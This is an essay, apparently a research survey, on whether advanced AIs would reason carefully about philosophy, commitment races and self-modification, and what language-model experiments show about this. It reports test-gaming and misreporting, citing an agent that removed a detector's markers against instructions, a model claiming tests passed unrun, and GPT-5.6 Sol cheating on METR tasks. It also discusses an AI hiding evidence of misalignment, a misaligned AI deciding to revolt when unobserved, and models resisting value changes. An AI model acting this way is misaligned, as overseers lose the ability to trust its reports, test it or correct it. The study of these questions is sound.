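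Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has raised this worry for many years. The research organisation Forethought interviewed him about whether AIs will inevitably be less competent at philosophy and strategy than at coding, mathematics and science. Dai (2019) argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He first saw three ways to get them. Humans could answer the questions and program the answers into an AI, the AI could learn to do philosophy from humans, or humans could solve "metaphilosophy", which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof of a conjecture even when they don't know whether it is true, but philosophers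 have no similar agreement on what would settle a philosophical question.

Others later suggested that humanity could halt technological progress and think for thousands or millions of years, or that obedient AIs could keep their users safe until some of those users found the answers. Dai thinks something would probably go wrong with any of these plans in a competitive world. *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that lack of time may not be the main problem, because humans are themselves unsafe builders and overseers of powerful AI.

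Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned in the comments whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. He suggested that AIs may have more room to improve at philosophy, because humans are only just capable of it and other animals can't do it at all, but he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that developers may spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. That is a good reason to expect a gap while humans direct the training. A superintelligence that directed its own training could close the gap if it wanted to, but it would first have to notice that its philosophy was poor.

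### What counts as a mistake

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about the decisions that advanced AIs will face, calls the ideas that cause this problem "wisdom concepts". Our view of a wisdom concept affects what we count as a catastrophic mistake, and no view of it is clearly verifiable as more correct than the others. His examples include theories of rational belief, theories of rational choice, and anthropic reasoning, which is about what an observer should infer from its own existence and situation.

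The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why testing can't answer some questions. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first time. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say a half and others say a third. If the researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times, there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so heads will have come up in about half of the tosses and a third of the wakings. Both sides predict these figures, so repeating the experiment can't settle the dispute.

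A misaligned AI could face a similar question when deciding whether to move against its developers. Suppose the paperclip machine thinks there is a 50% chance that its developers run it only once, for real, and a 50% chance that they also run it in 99 simulated tests that look the same from inside. If it reasons like someone who answers "a half", it puts the chance that it is in a test at 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50%. If it reasons like someone who answers "a third", it gives more weight to the possibility that contains more copies of itself, and puts the chance at 99/101, or about 98%.

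If the machine revolts in a test, its developers will see what it wants and may never release it, which would be a catastrophic error by its own standard. Suppose it will revolt only if it puts the chance of a test below 90%, and that two ways of reasoning about its own existence give figures on either side of that threshold. Whether it revolts then depends on which way it reasons. Even if it badly wants to avoid the error, rechecking its calculation won't help, because neither calculation contains a mistake in arithmetic. It might learn afterwards whether it was in a test, but that wouldn't tell it which figure it should have started with.

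DiGiovanni makes the same point with an imaginary dialogue between two copies of an aligned AI that is as capable as possible wherever it can get objective feedback. One copy estimates a 0.213 probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind this estimate. The first replies that they have worked well before, but its record consists of questions with checkable answers. The copies could ask more copies to reflect, but those would start from the same principles.

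DiGiovanni concludes that humans can't leave all such thinking to future AIs, because the first AIs they rely on will pass their starting attitudes on to their successors. This resembles the problem of flawed priors and decision rules, which an agent uses to judge its own improvements. Outsiders could often see those flaws, but even outsiders disagree about which philosophical attitudes are mistaken.

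### When haste pays

An agent can also have a reason to stop thinking early. Suppose two agents must divide 10 units of a resource. If their demands add up to more than 10, they fight, and each loses 100. If both think it through, they settle on 5 each. But one could commit to demanding 8 before thinking about anything else. A careful opponent that learns of this commitment can take 2 or lose 100, so it takes 2. If both agents commit to demanding 8, each loses 100.

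| | The other waits and thinks | The other commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait and think** | 5 | 2 |
| **Commit to 8** | 8 | −100 |

Kokotajlo (2019) calls this kind of contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and so ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being first can depend on whether an agent commits before learning of its opponent's commitment, rather than on which commitment came earlier in time, so learning more can weaken an agent's position.

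If p is the chance that the other agent commits early, the two options are worth:

Commit to 8: 8(1 − p) − 100p = 8 − 108p

Wait and think: 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p

Committing is better if p, the chance that the other agent commits, is below 1/35 (about 2.9%). Suppose each agent puts p at 1%. Each calculates that committing is worth 6.92 and waiting 4.97, so both commit and both lose 100. Both calculated correctly, but each was too sure that the other would wait.

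A larger possible loss makes waiting more attractive, just as it made checking more attractive to the overconfident agent in an earlier section. If each agent would lose 1,000 in a fight, a 0.3% suspicion would be enough to make an agent wait. But the other agent can work this out too, and committing is most attractive against an opponent that is almost certain to wait.

An AI may not learn p from experience either, since it might meet another superintelligence only once. DiGiovanni adds that agents in this position may deliberately ignore some evidence about each other, because an agent that adjusts to what it learns is easier to coerce. His examples mostly concern acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate try to cooperate by predicting each other's decisions.

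Agents can end up fighting even if neither wants more than it considers fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish bullies heavily. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than a side would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

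The two solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose A can use all 10 units, B can use at most 5, and each gets nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.7 and B about 3.3, so that each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11.7 units. Each regards the other as a bully, and no test could show either of them that it had the wrong idea of fairness.

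### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that an AI may make its commitments before it becomes a superintelligence, in response to the objection that a superintelligence wouldn't be so stupid. Both sides would benefit if they learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing earlier.

Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could make more credible commitments than humans, and more devastating ones, because an AI can alter its code. Some AIs would also be harder to retaliate against and might care less about their reputation. Perhaps an AI that fell for this argument for acting at once would fall for many others and be too foolish to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem, but he isn't certain.

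*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that there is no hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other's commitment. It can also make its punishments proportionate. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. The process stops when each has 47%, so each loses only 3% of the pie compared with an even split. In the example with 10 units, a rule like this would replace the loss of 100 with a much smaller one.

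The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument that there is no hurry. An agent could decide to stand firm against everyone except opponents that fixed their demands without knowing about this exception. The exception seems harmless, because it can't encourage opponents that didn't know about it. But if many agents make the same exception, blindly fixing a demand becomes a winning strategy again. The author still thinks proportionate punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

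A commenter suggests refusing unfair demands even at a loss. If the careful agent refuses a demand of 8 one time in 30, making that demand is worth about 4.4 to the opponent, which is less than the 5 it gets from waiting. This deters an opponent that can foresee the refusal. Against one that can't, the careful agent gets −1.4 on average, compared with 2 if it always gives in. An agent therefore has to judge what kind of opponent it is likely to meet before it can tell which policy is the mistake.

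It could try to postpone this judgement by committing to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted at the start. DiGiovanni sees promise in this, but points out that the agent must define "wiser" in terms it understands now. If it defined a wiser version as one with the same principles for choosing a prior, and later concluded that rational belief doesn't involve priors, its commitment would bind it to a theory it had rejected.

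### Reasons for optimism

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes a detailed case for optimism. It puts the odds at about 60% that humans could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Another is that humans gained some philosophical ability as a by-product of general intelligence, which evolution produced by selecting for reproduction, while developers could aim at philosophical ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so large numbers of fast AIs could make quick progress.

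The essay suggests that philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But a grader may mistake persuasive reasoning for good reasoning, and this risk, like the risk from repeated self-modification, adds up with each round.

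Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, is to train several superintelligences that reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuition and others on simplicity. Developers would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask it the questions whose answers can't be checked. This should expose methods that are bad in general, but it can't separate methods that do equally well on every checkable question, as the rival answers to Sleeping Beauty do. The essay acknowledges that good reasoning may only make an agent's beliefs consistent, in which case an agent that starts with the wrong intuitions stays wrong.

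Others are less hopeful that philosophical ability will arrive without special effort. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion put the chance at "maybe 30 or 40%" that a superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default if developers achieve intent alignment, meaning that the AI tries to do what its operator wants. By "competent" the participant meant that the AI wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. The estimate was low partly because o1, the leading language model at the time, had improved much more in subjects with clear answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in writing.

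The participant was replying to someone who distinguishes weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Strong competence also covers questions that may have no factual answer, such as those about the nature of morality. That person expects AIs to have some weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence, because it is useful and developers can test for it in small artificial settings where they know the answers. They make no such claim about strong competence.

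Some of a misaligned AI's most important questions are among the more tractable ones. For instance, whether a successor will share its goal has a factual answer, and an AI could practise on weaker systems whose goals it already knew. It may not be able to practise in this way on questions such as how to reason about being in a simulation or what a fair division is.

### Human-like philosophy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks philosophy matters because it is how we extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. An AI much more persuasive than any human will have ways of influencing people that nobody has considered before. To avoid manipulating them, it must extend the concept of manipulation to cases that humans may not understand. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, so Carlsmith asks for "human-like"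 philosophy, which extends our concepts in ways we would endorse.

He expects a superintelligence to be capable of this, since it would know how humans reason, but thinks it will be harder to make it actually reason that way. He is fairly optimistic about the consequences of failure, because people make philosophical mistakes constantly and most are not disastrous. An unsure AI can often ask, and it needs no sophisticated philosophy to see that its makers wouldn't want it to kill everyone. He also thinks humanity needs to take only the next few steps well and can leave many questions until later. He worries more about manipulation, because while humans work on everything else, they will be relying on AIs that could manipulate them.

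A misaligned AI would have to extend its own concepts too. Suppose the paperclip machine learns to make paperclips a thousandth of the usual length, width and thickness. The steel in one ordinary paperclip is enough for a billion of these, but they are too small to hold paper. If they count as paperclips, a machine that makes ordinary ones gives up almost all the paperclips it could have had, but if they don't, a machine that turns all its steel into tiny ones will have none. Measuring them more precisely won't settle whether they count. Whatever the machine's training produced might already settle it, but may not if the machine never saw such paperclips in training.

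Much of the case for philosophical caution therefore also applies to a misaligned AI. It could lose a commitment race as badly as an aligned one, because the numbers in the table don't depend on what the agents want the resource for. Training that rewards checkable answers would neglect philosophical reasoning in both.

But the paperclip machine wouldn't need to answer many of the questions that concern Dai, such as which beings matter morally or how to compare a large happy population with a small one, except to predict humans who care about them. It also wouldn't benefit from safeguards that depend on trusting humans, because it would be unlikely to ask its developers whether a plan to deceive them was wise, or to let human philosophers correct its idea of a good outcome. It could still run Shulman's competition among its own copies, but would then face the same doubt about methods that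 tie.

The estimate of 30 to 40% doesn't apply to such a machine, because it assumes successful intent alignment and defines competence by what happens to humanity. Alignment training might also affect an AI's philosophy. Some people worry that training an AI to be sure it should serve humans would suppress reasoning that might raise doubts about this. If so, training that fails to give an AI the intended goal could still distort its reasoning.

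### Building wisdom into an AI

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, considers the view that sufficient intelligence brings wisdom. On this view, an intelligent agent will think long-term, consider everyone affected and avoid irreversible losses, because doing so helps it achieve any goal. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* predicts that superhuman AIs will be wise. It defines wisdom as a set of rules of thumb for predicting what would happen to an agent that used other rules of thumb.

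Chang replies that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced", because a wise agent questions its goal while an intelligent one only pursues it. He proposes a separate layer that makes an AI state, before it acts, how far ahead it is looking, whom it is taking into account and what it could not undo. He hasn't yet tested his argument in experiments, but it gives good reason to doubt that the paperclip machine would take humans into account or question its goal of making paperclips. It gives much less reason to doubt that the machine would look ahead and avoid losses it couldn't undo, since those habits help it make paperclips.

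*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AIs better metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. It argues that wisdom helps people with problems that analysis can't solve, such as choices between values with no common scale, or situations far outside anyone's experience. People use rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules conflict, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do in a commitment race. A wise person finds out what information is missing, decides which rule suits the situation, and checks whether the result makes sense. One of the paper's examples is a cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history.

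Ordinary training might not produce this ability, because it usually rewards a model's answer and not the reasoning behind it. Johnson and colleagues suggest first training a model to recognise when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate, and then training it to carry the strategy out. Alternatively, developers could reward a model only when it chose both a good strategy and a good answer. Other proposals would change how the system works:

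- It could pause whenever its confidence fell below a set level, then reconsider or seek outside verification.
- It could keep a reliability score for each source of information, and lower the score when the source led it into errors.
- A separate module, or several independently trained AIs, could look for faults in its reasoning before it acted.

Human experts would test the results by scoring an AI's reasoning about difficult dilemmas as well as its final choice. Johnson and colleagues admit that no such test can replace real-world experience, so they recommend introducing these systems slowly.

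These measures would probably catch many ordinary mistakes. They would help less with wisdom concepts, because a human expert who scores an answer about fairness or Sleeping Beauty has to rely on some view of the question. A pause triggered by low confidence wouldn't stop an agent that was wrongly sure its opponent would wait. Independent critics might help more if they didn't share the agent's assumptions.

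Johnson and colleagues also suggest that wiser machines might not be more dangerous, since people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. One explanation they consider is that cooperation often benefits even selfish people, who have reputations to protect and will deal with the same partners again. This is little reassurance about a misaligned superintelligence without rivals, because it would have no such partners. If its goal were to make more paperclips, it could pursue that goal while being humble about its forecasts, attentive to what humans were likely to do, and patient.

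## What language models show about capability and careful reasoning

The paperclip machine is imaginary, but researchers can run experiments on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software and do research tasks. An experiment might show what a model can do, what it does when it is being scored, or what it values, and these are easy to confuse. A student who hands in a correct answer may have solved the problem or copied the solution, and even if she solved it, she may care only about her mark. Whether an AI would value its own rationality is a question about values, but most of the evidence is about what models can do and how they behave when scored.

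### Consistent preferences

Omohundro predicted that a self-improving AI would get rid of circular preferences, like those of the agent that drives endlessly between three cities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

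A model that tossed a coin for every answer would have circular preferences in 25% of all sets of three events. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function, in which every event x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

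where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if x's average is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility, in that they valued a gamble closer to the average value of its outcomes. In another test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The larger the model, the more it ranked the starting points as if it valued them for where they led. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to have been using what they knew about causes and effects. This is some evidence that models value things as means to an end, though the scenarios did not test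 whether they value accurate reasoning in this way.

The preferences were less accurate at predicting models' answers to open questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting to save from a museum fire, even the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60% of the time.

The study supports Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will have consistent preferences, but not his explanation. He thought an AI would repair its circular preferences because they waste its resources. Nobody offered these models any trades, and the models did not repair themselves. Training made the larger ones more consistent, perhaps because they had learned more from the preferences people express in writing. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data also explains why larger models' preferences are more alike.

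### Inconsistent mistakes

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, some of whom listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Within each category, entities ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence.

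Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and gave several reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the word differently. People may also mistake a clever animal's plans for confusion because the plans are harder to follow. For example, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because it does more things that we don't understand.

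He later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

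Suppose a question has two possible answers. On half of its attempts, a model gives the right answer a probability of 99%, and on the other half it gives the wrong answer 99%. Under the paper's logarithmic formula, its average error is about 2.3, and variance makes up about 70% of that. If it gave each answer 50% every time, its error would be about 0.7, all of it bias. The error would be lower because the probabilities reflected the model's uncertainty, even though it had no more information about the answer.

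Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for probabilities, so those models could have used them to express doubt. When much of a model's error is still variance, its probabilities must change considerably between attempts. This suggests that a model's confidence on a single attempt can be a poor guide to whether it would reach the same answer again, which is a form of the overconfidence discussed in earlier sections.

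The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this. But when Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were much less coherent, although about as accurate.

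Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained their own models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. An AI that developed in this way could have a clear goal and still fail to achieve it because of an erratic mistake.

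### How both findings can be right

Mazeika and colleagues combined a model's repeated answers before checking for circular preferences, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Mazeika and colleagues also asked for one-letter answers, whereas incoherence grew most clearly when models reasoned for a long time. Consistent preferences can coexist with inconsistent mistakes, just as a chess player can always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, yet blunder in a different way in every long game.

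Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.04 and 0.06. The large model is more accurate and varies less between attempts, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small model. Calling a model "more incoherent" therefore describes its remaining errors and does not mean that its behaviour as a whole is more chaotic.

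The distinction between bias and variance matters for catastrophic errors because an agent can catch inconsistent mistakes, but not consistent ones, by repeating its reasoning. If a check gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time at random, the majority verdict of three independent checks is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. If the paperclip machine were consistently wrong about its second power station, 32 copies of it would all approve the same disastrous plan.

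Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. It could still compare several plans before acting. Most models also became slightly more coherent when allowed to reason for longer, and the researchers suggest that the models used the extra time to backtrack and correct themselves. These experiments show that repeated checking works, but they don't show that a model would choose to spend extra computation on it, because the researchers decided how much the models would reason and how many answers to average.

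### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The original Gödel machine waits for a proof before it changes its code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that relies on tests instead. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The system keeps every working version of the agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

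1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of the improvement remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved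 59.5%.

Some of the new features were better editing tools. Others made the agent more careful, for example by having it attempt a problem several times and use a language model to choose the best solution. This supports the claim that careful checking helps achieve a goal, at least in programming. But the system favoured these features because they raised scores, so their survival is not evidence that the agent wanted to reason well.

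Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than the versions they came from. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both. When the researchers kept only the latest working version and discarded the archive, a bad change made later progress harder. An AI that modified itself without keeping earlier versions would face the same difficulty, and might not have a researcher to restart it.

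Humans still controlled much of the process, including the language model, the tests and the method for choosing which agent to modify. Some other systems leave less to humans. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform. That is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, because his machine also had to account for the later effects of a change.

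### The version that removed the detector

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and result instead of running the command. In one case, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool it had not used.

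One version of the agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then had no markers to find, but the model could still invent results. Another version scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault.

The first version resembles the paperclip machine that puts a photograph of a full warehouse in front of its camera. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means optimising the measurement instead of solving the problem. The agent may not have been trying to defeat the detector, since a comment in its new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. But the system rewards any high score, so it would have favoured this version even if the agent had removed the markers by accident.

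A self-improving AI that relied on tests could lose its ability to notice errors in the same way. Hiding the tests helps. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's checking code because objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see it. An AI that ran its own improvement would find this harder, because it would have to hide the tests from itself.

### How much AI research AI does

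Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure comes from a scale of automation that runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI does most of the task after a human gives a high-level instruction, and the human supervises. At level 5, no human is involved. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

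Anthropic used Claude to make these measurements. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and organised them into 542 groups, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how much of the work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to misjudge its own contribution, the second model might well make the same mistake.

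Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean the work goes much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was twice as fast. People still have to check the results, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

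Anthropic doesn't rely on its AI agents to catch their own mistakes either. About 30,000 were running at any one time in August, and a monitor checked every action before it went ahead. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions, so the monitor blocked over 20,000 actions.

These figures measure what Claude can do and how people use it. They don't show that Claude wants to improve itself or build a successor, because humans started the work. A model that has learned to complete the tasks people give it would probably complete these too, whatever it valued. For the same reason, the figures don't refute Salib, who predicted that progress would level off only if AIs got their way.

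### Engineering and research judgement

AI systems have become very good at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the benchmark's scale.

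*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that they could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

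Two papers are too few to show how often this would happen, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that training on checkable answers improves other abilities less. An agent can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but an experiment can run without errors and still fail to answer the question. An AI that wanted to know whether its successor would share its goal would face an open-ended research problem of this kind, and strong engineering skills could help it build the successor before it had solved that problem.

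### When a score depends on cheating

The research organisation METR (2026) ran into a different difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

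METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of Sol's ability depends on how METR treats these attempts:

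| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

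Finding hidden tests and working out how to exploit them takes considerable skill, so cheating is not a sign of poor reasoning. Whether cheating is a mistake by Sol's own standard depends on what Sol wants, if it wants anything. It failed if it wants to write the software the task describes, but if it wants a high score, it had accurate beliefs about the test and chose effective means. Or it may have no lasting goal and just repeat the kinds of moves that training rewarded. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

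The openness of the cheating may be more informative about carefulness. A misaligned AI with long-term plans would have good reason not to cheat where its testers might notice, because they might retrain it or decline to release it. Sol often cheated fairly openly, which is weak evidence that it was not following such a plan carefully. However, METR also observed Sol reasoning about the test it was in, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

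METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. But METR would worry more if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Penalising the cheating that developers catch could teach a model either to do tasks properly or to be careful not to get caught, and the two resulting models might behave identically in a test.

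### Whether models want to keep their values

Mazeika and colleagues also examined how models rate futures in which their own preferences have changed. Suppose a model slightly preferred A to B and strongly preferred C to D. The researchers would describe one future in which the model preferred B to A and another in which it preferred D to C, then have it compare these futures with other events. If it rated the second future lower, it was more averse to losing the stronger preference.

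They repeated this for many pairs and calculated the correlation between the strength of a preference and the model's rating of a future in which that preference had reversed. The correlation fell as models became larger, which means that larger models were less willing to accept changes to the preferences they held most strongly.

We would expect this if larger models were becoming more like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges a change to its goal by its current goal. A simpler explanation is that people often write that they would hate to lose their deepest values, and larger models may be better at reproducing this attitude. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

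The experiment also told the model that its preference would change, whereas Salib's AI has to work out for itself that a new version might value casting metal instead of bending it. A model could rate losing its values as very bad and still install an upgrade that changed them, because it had not foreseen the effect. A closer test would be to offer a model a useful upgrade with a hidden effect on its goals and see whether it investigates before accepting.

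### From language models to a superintelligence

A question that is hard for one model may be easy for a better one. In the Qwen3 experiments, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, so a superintelligence might be very coherent on every task humans could set it. Its inconsistent errors would then appear mainly in tasks that were hard even for it, such as designing a mind more capable than its own, where a mistake could be impossible to undo.

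Inconsistency might not make a superintelligence less powerful. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the coherent fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability still rises from 80 to 400. He also allows that a sufficiently intelligent agent might study its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, as Omohundro expected. We can't learn whether this would happen from models that become more consistent only because developers train them differently.

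Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to be more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But most of their tasks had correct answers, so there was little difference between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Their analysis makes an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. A more capable model may then make fewer random mistakes and get better at what the training rewards, but it will keep the error that comes from the reward itself. Its remaining failures would be mostly consistent, much like those of the misaligned superintelligence in the standard argument.

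Researchers could test whether a model values careful reasoning as a means by offering it a check that uses up some of its score but might prevent a much larger loss. They could vary the points the check uses and the size of the loss, as in the example of the power station, and use tasks unlike any in the model's training. If the model chose the check only when the loss it could expect to avoid was larger than the points it gave up, that would be some evidence that it cared about being right for the sake of its score. The experiment would work less well on a misaligned superintelligence, which might recognise the test, want something other than the score, and choose whatever answers made its developers trust it.
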